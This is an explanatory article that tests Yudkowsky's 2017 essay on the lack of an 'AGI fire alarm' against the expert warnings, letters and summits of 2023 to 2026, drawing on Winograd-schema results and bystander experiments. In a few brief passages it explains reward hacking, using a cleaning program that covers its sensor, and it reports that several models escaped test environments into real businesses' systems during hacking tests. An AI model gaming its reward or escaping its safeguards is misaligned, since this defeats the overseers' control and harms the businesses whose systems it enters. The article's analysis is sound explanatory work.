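# The 2017 prediction that no fire alarm would precede AGI, tested against the expert warnings of 2023

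## The essay, the terms and the events in brief

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 13 October 2017 on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, co-founded MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that at the time worked mainly on technical research into keeping very capable AI safe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Yudkowsky predicted that no event short of a working AGI would bring everyone to accept, openly and together, that the time to prepare for it had come. He expected AGI to have no equivalent of the fire alarm, which serves that purpose for people in a building.

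Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful work on its dangers yet. Their position implied waiting until some later event showed that AGI was near. He drew on a psychology experiment and the history of flight and nuclear energy to argue that no event would convince everyone of this. Less than six years later, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and later that year governments held a summit on AI safety. More warnings followed, up to 2026, so there is now a record to check the forecast against.

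### AI in October 2017

The most famous AI system at the time was AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind that played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Go is a board game with far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and some people had predicted that computers would not master it until AI research was close to its goal. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first, in May 2017.

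Programs that used language were much weaker. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa could carry out short spoken commands, but no chatbot could keep up a sensible conversation on a subject the user chose. Researchers tested part of this ability with Winograd schemas, short sentences in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "the cup would not go into the box because it was too big", "it" must be the cup. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" must be the box. Guessing gives the right answer half the time. Yudkowsky quoted a conference panellist who put a recent result at 50 to 60 percent, and he mentioned a later paper that reached 70 percent. The transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and its successors, was four months old.

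By 2017, worry about AGI was already public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, Elon Musk had tweeted about it, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had openly taken up the cause. The MIRI newsletter that announced the essay also linked to news that Hillary Clinton and Vladimir Putin had voiced worries about AI. But the organisations working on the problem were small. In the same newsletter, MIRI thanked the investor Jaan Tallinn and a Berkeley charity for a grant of $100,000, and reported a pledge of $55,000 from the gambling company PokerStars. OpenAI, which would later release ChatGPT, was less than two years old, and Anthropic, now one of its main rivals, did not yet exist.

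### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ, which matters for a forecast that runs until AGI exists, because people may disagree about whether a system shows the beginnings of AGI or is nowhere near it. A survey of researchers that Yudkowsky cited used a demanding definition, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Other people use the term for something well short of that. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, described the AI of its day as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". In support, it cited, among other works, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on OpenAI's model GPT-4.

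Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. This is hard because developers train AI systems rather than writing out their goals line by line. Suppose that engineers train a program to clean a room by giving it a numerical reward whenever its sensors register that the room is clean. The program may learn to seek the sensor reading instead of a clean room, and it could also get that reading by covering the sensor. In 2017 Yudkowsky included a version of this problem among those that alignment researchers were trying to solve. The term also appears in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which the signing governments listed problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" among the possible sources of substantial risk. When Yudkowsky wrote about acting on AGI, he mostly meant doing alignment research.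 People who issued warnings later often meant other actions, such as halting the training of new models or passing laws.

"Takeoff" is the field's word for the passage from modest AI to AI far beyond humans. An abrupt takeoff takes hours to months, and people see little effect beforehand. A gradual one takes years and has large visible effects along the way, for example on jobs and the economy. The usual reason for expecting an abrupt takeoff is that AI might take over AI research. Each generation of systems would then build a better one, and do it faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. The speed of takeoff affects how many signs people would see before AGI and how long they would have to respond. Yudkowsky did not commit to one speed in the essay, but he gave a sizeable probability to outsiders noticing almost nothing until the end, much as most of the world first learned of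 atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

Common knowledge is a stronger condition than everybody knowing something. Suppose ten people in an office have each read in private that the firm is about to close. All ten know it, but each may believe that the other nine don't, so nobody brings it up. If the director then announces the closure at a meeting, they learn that the others know, and that the others know that they know, so they can now talk about it, even though they have learned nothing new about the firm. Logicians write E(*p*) for "everyone in the group knows *p*". A fact *p* is common knowledge when E(*p*), E(E(*p*)), E(E(E(*p*))) and so on without end are all true. Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, used this idea to restate Yudkowsky's claim: no development in AI will give the world common knowledge that alarm about AGI is socially acceptable and not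 embarrassing.

A fire alarm, in the essay's sense, is an event that makes it common knowledge that it is time to act on AGI and that doing so is socially safe. This differs from evidence of danger. Smoke coming from under a door is good evidence of a fire, and better evidence than a ringing bell, since most alarms turn out to be drills or faults. But people who see smoke can each wonder whether the others think it serious, while people who hear a bell know that everyone has heard it and that nobody will think them foolish for leaving. Similarly, a breakthrough in AI could be strong evidence that AGI is close without being a fire alarm, if respected researchers still disputed what it meant.

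AISafety.info, in *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, gives the example of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The medal would count as a fire alarm if people widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. Without that agreement, it would be one more piece of evidence. (AI systems first reached gold-medal scores in 2025.) The page also lists feats that many people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including chess, Go, passing as human in conversation, making art and driving cars. According to AISafety.info, there was never widespread agreement about any of them.

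A warning shot is an incident in which an AI does visible harm or misbehaves. A fire alarm need not involve harm; the mathematics medal, for example, would hurt nobody. AI Impacts points out that writers use "warning shot" inconsistently. *Warning shot*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, limits the term to global catastrophes that make people more careful about later ones. It calls anything milder that raises concern, even a persuasive book, a "warning sign". AISafety.info's *What is a “warning shot”?* also records a looser usage that includes an AI that tries to escape its safeguards but is caught before it does damage.

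Some events in 2026 fit the looser usage but not the narrow one. A researcher at Anthropic recounted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, that several models got out of their test environments and into the systems of real businesses while companies were testing the models' hacking skills.

### The events, 2022 to 2026

Five years after the essay, OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, a chatbot that could hold a conversation. It published sample exchanges alongside those of an older model, InstructGPT. Asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT described how excited he was to be there. ChatGPT first stated that Columbus died in 1506, then answered as if the visit had happened. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, but made it free to use. The main events that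 bear on Yudkowsky's forecast begin with that release.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which HISTORY.com's editors (2025), in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, call more sophisticated than Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, its next major model, as Guzman (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, put this date on the pause letter, a request to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
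- 1 May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced that he had left Google "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), made public the extinction statement, a single sentence on the risk of extinction from AI.
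- 30 October 2023: President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on safe AI, which President Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025; both dates are in NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.
- 1 and 2 November 2023: Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration, as the UK government (2023) announced.
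- 28 July 2026: Employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI research.
- 7 or 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in public over the danger of AI; Nolan puts the announcement on the Monday, PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) on the Tuesday.

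Anyone could sign the pause letter. Kahn (2023) reported just over 1,100 signatures in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, a week after the date on the letter, and the count later reached 31,810. The letter of July 2026 was for employees of companies that build the most advanced models. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, and Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 a day later in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By early September there were more than 1,300.

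Coxon acted alone, and his post had more than 115 million views when he spoke to Axios for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He had been at Anthropic for four months, after a longer period at OpenAI, and he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

Warnings also continued in the years between the Bletchley summit and the employees' letter. The Future of Life Institute lists a statement from September 2025 that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

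Some of the people behind these documents explained them in the essay's terms. In a short preface to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, its organisers wrote that it can be difficult to voice concern over the most severe risks, and that they also meant the statement to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared that concern. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which he said "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". AISafety.info reports that some observers saw features of a fire alarm in the release of ChatGPT, since it made the public more aware of what AI could do and was followed by a marked rise in attention to AI safety.

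Do these events refute the forecast of 2017, or did the warnings sound without changing what people did?

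## What the essay argued and what it predicted

Yudkowsky's essay made several predictions. He stated some flatly and hedged others, and the same event can support one and count against another, so whether the 2023 warnings bear him out depends on which prediction is tested. The predictions came from his argument about why people put off work on AGI and why no later event would make them stop delaying.

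### The argument against waiting

Yudkowsky answered people who wanted to wait to prepare for AGI with a comparison from Stuart Russell. If astronomers detected an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start asking that day what to do about it. Some of the work might have to wait, but anyone who had thought it through could say which work, until when, and why. Yudkowsky knew of no such timetable for AGI. He inferred that the people who said "later" had not looked hard for things to do now, and he suggested that they spend two hours by the clock trying to think of some.

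Anyone waiting for a sign that AGI is near also assumes that people will recognise it. Yudkowsky doubted this, because flight and nuclear energy had seemed decades away even to their inventors a few years before they arrived. He argued that a technology arrives when the best-informed team can build it, and that the problem looks harder than it is to everyone else because they know less. Researchers who can't see how anyone could build AGI are mostly describing the limits of their own knowledge. They might say the same thing, and feel the same way, whether AGI is fifty years away or two.

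Yudkowsky also argued that tools improve. He asked on Twitter how old a neural network result had to be before a single graduate student could reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was five years. Frontier researchers don't feel this improvement, he argued, because companies pay them to do whatever is still hard, so their jobs would feel just as difficult the year before AGI as they did in 2017.

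GeekWire, a technology news site, reported an example of the reasoning he had in mind. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, said in 2015 that human-level understanding would not arrive "even in 20 years". He explained that scientists had not begun to work out how to ask a computer a question such as whether to invest in a company, and that a computer had no chance of solving problems that people could not yet formulate. This explanation describes what scientists did not know in 2015 but leaves open how soon they would learn it, although Etzioni also thought that progress was slow.

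### The panel's two answers

Yudkowsky suspected that most confident talk of distant AGI had no model of progress behind it. He based this partly on a survey in which a change of wording moved researchers' estimates by decades, but mainly on an exchange at a conference. Most members of a panel of famous researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than before. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles on which random guessing scores 50 percent. Yudkowsky thought that someone who can rule out AGI for decades should find it easy to name smaller things that will not happen in two years.

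Yudkowsky did not name the conference, but it was probably the one whose programme appears in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017). On 7 January 2017, eight researchers, including Etzioni and DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis, sat on a panel there about creating human-level AI. Yudkowsky attended the conference and mentioned that Hassabis was present when he asked his question. If so, the two years ended in January 2019.

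Most of the scores below come from *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). The two for 2017 and 2018 come from the encyclopedia article *Winograd Schema Challenge*.

| Date | Best score | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | 60 pronoun problems, at the only contest ever held |
| Early 2017 | 70% | 70 problems picked by hand from the standard set |
| June 2018 | 63.7% | The full standard set of 273 |
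| May 2019 | 72.5% | The full standard set |
| June 2019 | 89.0% | A related set, part of a wider language benchmark |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | The full standard set |

So the panellist was right, by about five months for 80 percent and about ten months for 90 percent. The 70 percent result, which Yudkowsky thought might be making the panellist nervous, covered only a quarter of the questions. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), no program did better than chance on the original questions until 2018, and the first to do so scored 57.1 percent. The anecdote is poor evidence that experts cannot see two years ahead, but it does support Yudkowsky's view that they get little notice. In the middle of 2018 the best program's score was still closer to chance than to the human score of 92 to 96 percent, and less than eighteen months later a program had almost matched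 human performance.

The panel's silence is also weak evidence. In *Seek Fair Expectations of Others Models*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2017) accepted the essay's central claim and called the question excellent, but thought it unfair to expect the panel to have an answer ready. To answer well, a panellist has to decide whether "very confident" means 90 percent or 99, settle what "impressive" means, search every feat he can think of for the least impressive one, and allow for the chance that Hassabis will have DeepMind do it. If he names something that then happens, his reputation suffers. Mowshowitz thought that pausing and speaking tentatively was the right response to a hard new question.

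Mowshowitz also denied that long-range forecasts have to rest on short-range ones. Believing that AGI needs a different kind of thought from anything machine learning produces implies almost nothing about the next two years. One reader drew a comparison with climate scientists, who can project a trend without knowing next month's weather. Another objected that if no achievement would ever make a person expect AGI sooner, it is hard to see what could prove that person wrong. Mowshowitz did agree with the essay's main point, though. People who say AGI is near look foolish if it fails to appear, so experts have a reason to say "decades" whatever their models imply.

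### Why no achievement would settle the matter

Yudkowsky expected evidence of AGI to appear, but he claimed that this evidence, which he compared to smoke under a door, "is always going to be arguable". One reason is that nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, and the first impressive tasks that computers manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Because of this selection effect, a computer's success at a seemingly hard task is partly evidence that the task was easier than people thought.

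An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that championship chess required general intelligence and that a simpler method would do. They gave a computer a 5 percent chance of becoming champion by 1997 in the first case and a 50 percent chance in the second. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, that year, the probability of the simpler method would have risen from 50 to about 91 percent, so this person would have learned mostly about chess.

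AlphaGo looked different to Yudkowsky because its makers had used fairly general methods. But he pointed out that anyone could publicly argue that Go had turned out easier than expected, and nobody could prove them wrong. Four days after the essay appeared, Mowshowitz described this view and thought it was reasonable to hold.

The same thing happened with the Winograd schemas. The June 2018 score came from the Google researchers Trinh and Le (2018), who had trained language models on large amounts of text and used them to score the possible answers. In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, they wrote that their system showed "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". Within months a commentary, *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018), listed what it called three serious flaws in the work and denied that such methods could be models of common sense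 at all.

After programs scored above 90 percent on the test, some of its designers concluded that it did not measure common sense. Kocijan and colleagues recall that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of them in 2011 that engineers would find tricks for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Other researchers later found that simple word statistics could solve 37 of the 273 questions. In one, a tree falls through a roof, and the question is what the owner will get repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a program can answer without any model of the scene.

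Yudkowsky found that leading scientists had in effect published three criteria for believing that AGI was near. They would believe it when they could see how to build AGI with their current tools, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when AI systems impressed them as smart in conversation. He thought none of these criteria would be met in time to serve as a warning. By the time a typical scientist saw how to build AGI, the best-informed team would be well ahead. Work at the frontier would never stop feeling difficult. He wrote that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI.

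He also doubted that people would respond well to a clear sign if they got one. He called this the law of continued failure. His example was a country that lets a nine-digit number serve as the password to a person's bank accounts, apparently a reference to American Social Security numbers. He argued that if thieves stole a hundred million of these numbers, the country would probably not fix the system, because a country able to learn from that disaster would not have built it. In MIRI's early years, he had noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. He expected people who meant to work on alignment later to keep putting it off too.

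He proposed a test for readers who felt too uncertain to act. The reader first imagines believing that AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years, and then imagines that everyone else believes it too and agrees on what to do at that point. If the second case feels very different, the hesitation comes from fear of standing alone, and better evidence about when AGI will arrive will not remove it. MIRI's announcement of the essay quoted his closing warning that people who wait will wait until it is "too late to help much, in the best case".

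### Six predictions

The forecast is spread over the second half of the essay. It consists of six predictions, which different kinds of evidence would support or undermine.

1. Before a working AGI exists, there will be no sign of it "that everyone knows and agrees on". The prediction gains support whenever respected researchers dispute what a new system means. It would fail if, after some event, nearly all of them openly treated AGI as close and knew that the others did too. Taken literally, "everyone" makes it almost impossible to refute, since one eminent doubter would save it. A fairer test is whether people can act on AGI without fear of looking foolish, since that is what he thought an alarm was for.

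2. People will stay about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end. He allowed for breakthroughs, more money and shorter estimates, but expected that after each breakthrough nobody would know how many more AGI needed. Widely scattered estimates support this. Estimates that drew together, for reasons that later proved sound, would count against it.

3. When only the last piece is missing, "prestigious heads of major AI research groups" will still be writing articles that dismiss worry about extinction. He expected them to recommend problems like bias in loan-approval software instead. If most heads of leading groups called extinction a serious risk, that would count against him. He gave no number, so two or three holdouts would satisfy his words, though hardly the picture he drew of a profession that mostly shrugs.

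4. If the public panics, it will do so by coincidence, through "terrible reasoning", and over "relatively trivial dangers". He suggested a Hollywood film as the trigger. This is a conditional prediction, and if no panic occurs it remains untested. Widespread alarm that followed real advances in AI, and concerned grave dangers, would count against it.

5. People who say "later" will go on saying it after each new advance. Testing this means following the same people over time. Average opinion in a field can shift because newcomers think differently, even while everyone who said "later" in 2017 still says it. Well-known researchers who once put the problem off and then took it up would count against the prediction.

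6. There is a significant chance that outsiders will see little before AGI arrives, as with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. He gave no figure, and no single outcome can refute an unspecified probability. Companies that keep their strongest systems to themselves make the scenario more plausible. Public releases of more and more capable systems make it less so. Even if a secret project finished an AGI tomorrow, outsiders would already have seen a great deal.

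### The strict and the broad reading

Yudkowsky was much surer of some of these predictions than of others. He wrote of the first, "So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period." He qualified the second with "so far as I can presently estimate" and "probably".

He also made up a scenario, for concreteness, in which opinion shifts late, though he thought its details unlikely. Papers appear faster and faster, showing AI doing things that had seemed hard and frightening, until even some people who pride themselves on scepticism suggest that AGI may be fifteen years away. The signs might become "so blatant, very soon before the end" that people feel free to say ten years. Even then, he wrote, "I would still expect there to be disagreement". He granted that some future surprise might leave people better informed than AlphaGo had: "It could happen! I can't see exactly how".

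On the strict reading, Yudkowsky predicted only that no sign will convince everyone before AGI exists. Grace restated the forecast in nearly this form, and AISafety.info similarly describes the thesis as a lack of agreement on any threshold. The late phase is compatible with this reading because some people keep disagreeing throughout. On the broad reading, he also predicted that opinion and public discussion would stay much the same until very near the end. This reading includes his predictions of lasting uncertainty, dismissive research heads and people who keep saying "later".

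Even with the essay's hedges, the broad reading holds only if AGI follows soon after opinion shifts. The essay placed the late phase in the "last couple of years or months". Suppose ten-year estimates became respectable in 2023. Someone who counts the systems of 2025 as AGI can say the essay allowed for this. But if AGI arrives in 2035, opinion shifted more than a decade before it, and the broad reading was wrong.

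His practical advice depends partly on the same distinction. If no sign will ever convince everyone, it makes no sense to wait for one that does. But a person could wait for a weaker sign, such as half of the leading researchers saying they are worried. The strict reading doesn't rule out that plan, so he needed either the broad reading or the law of continued failure to reject it.

### The twenty-sided die

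In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Scott used a probability example to illustrate the prediction of lasting uncertainty. He led MIRI's research team on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and act. He imagined rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, which takes 20 rolls on average. He knows in advance that just before the final roll he will still expect to need 20 more, which will be 19 too many, and that he can't avoid this error.

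If *E* is the expected number of remaining rolls, then *E* = 1 + (19/20)*E*, because the next roll counts as one and has a 19/20 chance of failing, which leaves the expected number still at *E*. Solving this gives *E* = 20. Past rolls do not appear in the equation, so the chance of rolling a 1 within the next 14 rolls is about 51 percent both at the start and after a hundred failures.

Now suppose that reaching the goal takes five visible stages, each completed by rolling a four-sided die until it shows a 1. A stage takes 4 rolls on average, so the average total is again 20. But an onlooker who has seen three stages completed knows that two remain and should expect only 8 more rolls. The total is also easier to forecast from the start. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is under 8 rolls, compared with more than 19 for the single die.

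Yudkowsky's second prediction assumes that AGI is like the first process. This assumption can hold even though AI research plainly has stages, as long as nobody knows how many are left, and he said that nobody would. If each stage takes four rolls on average and has a one-in-five chance of being the last, the average is still five stages. The chance of finishing on any given roll is now 1/4 × 1/5, or 1/20, the same as with the twenty-sided die, so somebody who has watched 30 stages end should still expect 20 more rolls.

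The model also allows for shorter timelines. If laboratories go from one roll a year to ten, the expected wait drops from twenty years to two, even though nobody has learned how many rolls are left. The assumption would fail if there were good reason to think that a known number of steps remained, or that some measurable quantity would reach a particular level just as AGI arrived. He thought people were unlikely to know either of these things until they had nearly solved the problem.

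### Constantin's objection

Sarah Constantin, who worked on applications of machine learning, wrote a comment explaining why she expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did. He had argued that people outside the leading project cannot tell how far it has got. She called this technically true but not probabilistic enough, because seeing no sign of advanced AI in the published research was at least weak evidence that nobody had it. New papers showed researchers doing less than she expected about as often as they showed them doing more. She would not expect that pattern if secret work were far ahead, unless the people doing it were unusually good at hiding it.

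Failed rolls of the die are uninformative only to someone who knows how many sides it has. Suppose it has either 20 sides or 100, with equal probability, so that the expected wait for a 1 is 60 rolls. After 20 rolls without a 1, the chance that it has 100 sides is about 70 percent, and the expected wait has grown to about 76 rolls. Quiet years should likewise move estimates of AGI's arrival somewhat later, and a run of unexpected successes should move them earlier. Her argument therefore gives no lasting reason to think AGI is distant.

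Constantin also gave positive reasons for her view. Progress on many tests seemed to come from adding computing power, AI systems were very bad at applying what they learned on one problem to another, and she expected strong AI to require new theoretical ideas. She was confident in rejecting the claim that strong AI was five to ten years away and would need no concepts beyond those in papers already published in 2017. That ten-year period ends in 2027. Those papers included the one describing the transformer, which ChatGPT was built on.

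One reader answered that nothing in Constantin's comment contradicted the argument about fire alarms. The reader thought the passage about the best-informed team explained why people would miss the signs, and did not imply that some company already had AGI. Constantin replied, "I guess I don't disagree with the 'no fire alarm' thing." Another reader wondered whether she had described an alarm, since the kind of conceptual breakthrough she was waiting for would presumably convince her. But this reader had not heard many others name that sign, and if each researcher is waiting for a different event, no single event will convince them all.

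Yudkowsky wrote that if one person specified an alarm, the next person to try would propose something completely different. Etzioni later proposed a set of warning signs that human-level AI was approaching, which he called "canaries" after the birds that miners once carried to detect gas. A commenter in an EA Forum discussion, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, replied that the plan works only if there is ample time between these signs and AGI, which other experts did not seem to expect.

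### Good conversation before AGI

Events have most directly tested the third of the scientists' criteria, an AI that seems smart in conversation. After ChatGPT came out, a reader returned to the comments under Yudkowsky's essay and said that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation. The reader asked whether it was already an AGI or whether this impression was wrong.

In 2022 ChatGPT fell far short of the demanding definition in the survey that Yudkowsky cited. By that standard, he was wrong to equate impressive conversation with AGI. If ChatGPT does count as AGI, then AGI arrived in 2022, and the period his forecast covered ended before the warnings of 2023, with no alarm having sounded in time.

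Yudkowsky's argument depended on the scientists' criteria being met only as AGI arrived, because he claimed they would be met too late to serve as a warning. But a scientist who had been waiting for an AI that could hold a conversation could have changed his mind in 2022 or 2023, when AGI had not yet been built.

This did not make ChatGPT a fire alarm. Anyone could say that conversation had turned out to need less intelligence than people thought, as others had said of chess and Go, and doubters could cite OpenAI's own warning about plausible nonsense. Yudkowsky had imagined that in the last years before AGI, sceptics would object that no AI could hold "a truly sensible conversation with a human". Whether sceptics could still say this after 2022 depends on what they would accept as sensible.

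## The experiments and historical cases behind the forecast

Yudkowsky based his claim that no alarm would precede AGI on a 1968 psychology experiment. He took from it the view that when a danger is ambiguous, people look to one another before reacting, and because everyone is trying to look calm, nobody acts. For his claim that even inventors fail to see a technology coming, he relied on stories about the first aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor.

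### The smoke experiment

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes an experiment in which male students at Columbia University were invited to an interview about life at a city university. Each student first filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room. After a few minutes, the experimenters blew white smoke into the room through a wall vent and watched from behind a one-way mirror. By the fourth minute, the smoke was thick enough to blur the students' sight and make breathing unpleasant. The experimenters stopped after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

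Eighteen of the 24 students who waited alone, or 75 percent, reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors who had instructions to notice the smoke, shrug and go on writing. Only one of these ten reported it. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the fumes away, but kept working on their questionnaires. In a third version, three students sat together, none of whom knew about the setup. Someone reported the smoke in three of the eight groups.

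If three students each had a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke and paid no attention to one another, at least one would report it in 1 − 0.25³ of groups, or over 98 percent. Only 38 percent of groups did, the rate expected if each student's chance had dropped to about 15 percent. Luck is an unlikely explanation, even with only eight groups. If the true reporting rate for lone students were just 50 percent, three or fewer of the eight groups would report the smoke about once in 800 tries.

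Latané and Darley thought that each student tried to appear calm while checking how the others were reacting, saw calm faces, and concluded that nothing was wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Consistent with this, the students who stayed said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two believed it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room.

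Yudkowsky's essay stressed the wish not to look panicky, while Latané and Darley thought that other people's calm changed what a student believed about the smoke. An alarm that makes it socially safe to react helps someone who already suspects a fire more than someone who believes the smoke is steam. Similarly, some researchers in 2017 may have been hiding a worry about AGI, while others may have been relaxed because their colleagues were.

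A second reason people in groups hold back is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves the job to someone else. Yudkowsky had described it in an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*. In another experiment by Latané and Darley, participants heard a person apparently having a seizure in a different room. Those who thought they were the only listener were more likely to help than those who thought four others could hear it too, and they reacted in less than a third of the time. The listeners could not see one another, so a wish to look calm explains little here. Grace pointed out that embarrassment alone does not easily explain this result.

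### Bystanders since 1968

Later research has confirmed that people help less when others are present, though usually by a smaller margin. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger et al., 2011) combined 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found an average effect of *g* = −0.35, where *g* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If half of people would help when alone, an effect of this size means that roughly 36 percent would help when others are present. On the same scale, the fall from 75 to 10 percent in the smoke experiment is almost two standard deviations, so Yudkowsky's example was unusually strong. The actors probably account for part of this, since the meta-analysis found a weaker effect when the other bystanders were genuine participants than when they were actors told to do nothing.

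The bystander effect also shrinks when the danger is plain. The British Psychological Society described an earlier experiment by Peter Fischer's team in which participants saw a man become violent and could help a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50 percent of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6 percent of those who sat with another person. When he was large and brutal, 44 percent of those who were alone and 40 percent of those with another person went to help. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt, which makes them more agitated and more willing to act.

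According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, the 2011 analysis demonstrated that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies and can even reverse. In that analysis, Fischer and colleagues found only that danger weakened the effect on average, and that in certain dangerous situations the presence of others did not reduce helping.

In 2017, the danger from AGI looked more like the smoke than the large man, because respected people disagreed about whether there was any danger at all. The bystander research therefore supports Yudkowsky's account of that period. But it also gives a reason to expect more people to speak up as AI systems become more obviously powerful, whereas he expected public discussion to stay much the same until near the end.

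Laboratory studies mostly measure whether one particular person acts, but a victim needs to know whether anyone will. For *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander stepped in during 90.9 percent of them. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by 1.10 (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.18).

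On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most people did nothing, but the victim still usually got help. In the smoke experiment, by contrast, the presence of others made it less likely that anyone would act. PsyPost notes that the researchers counted acts as mild as a calming touch, that the footage came from nightlife districts where some bystanders had probably been drinking, and that the design cannot establish causes. The researchers also did not compare these bystanders with people who were alone. In a university release on Medical Xpress (2019), they suggested that a clear sign of conflict prompts people to help, whatever the level of danger.

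How much this matters for AI depends on how many people have to act. A few dozen researchers can start a field of study even if everyone else does nothing, and Yudkowsky mostly wanted his readers to do that. But a halt to training new models requires nearly every leading developer to take part, so three or four willing developers out of sixteen would not be enough.

### What people do when an alarm rings

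Yudkowsky assumed that a real fire alarm overcomes this hesitation. Researchers at Brown University tested something close to this in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (2016). They told 150 participants that the study was about visual attention, then set off a fire alarm after ten minutes of a dull picture-matching task. Some participants were alone, while others stood beside an actor who either glanced at the alarm and carried on, or walked out. Half of the participants saw this through a virtual reality headset.

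The table compares the smoke experiment with the Brown study, whose published odds imply the counts for each room.

| Signal | Acted when alone | Acted beside passive company | Acted beside an actor who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, 1968 | 18 of 24 | 1 of 10 | Not tested |
| Alarm, real room | 17 of 25 | 3 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Alarm, virtual room | 9 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 15 of 25 |

In the real room, the alarm worked about as badly as the smoke had. When participants were with one calm companion, 22 of 25 stayed in the room, even though both people heard the siren, saw the flashing lights and could tell that the other had heard it too. Participants did leave when they saw somebody else go. They were in the middle of a paid task and may have suspected a test, which would make them slower to leave than people at home or at work. But the same was true of participants who were alone, and two-thirds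 of them left.

People ignore alarms outside laboratories too. *Why Building Occupants Ignore Fire Alarms* (Proulx, 2000) is a National Research Council of Canada bulletin on the problem.

### Grace's reply

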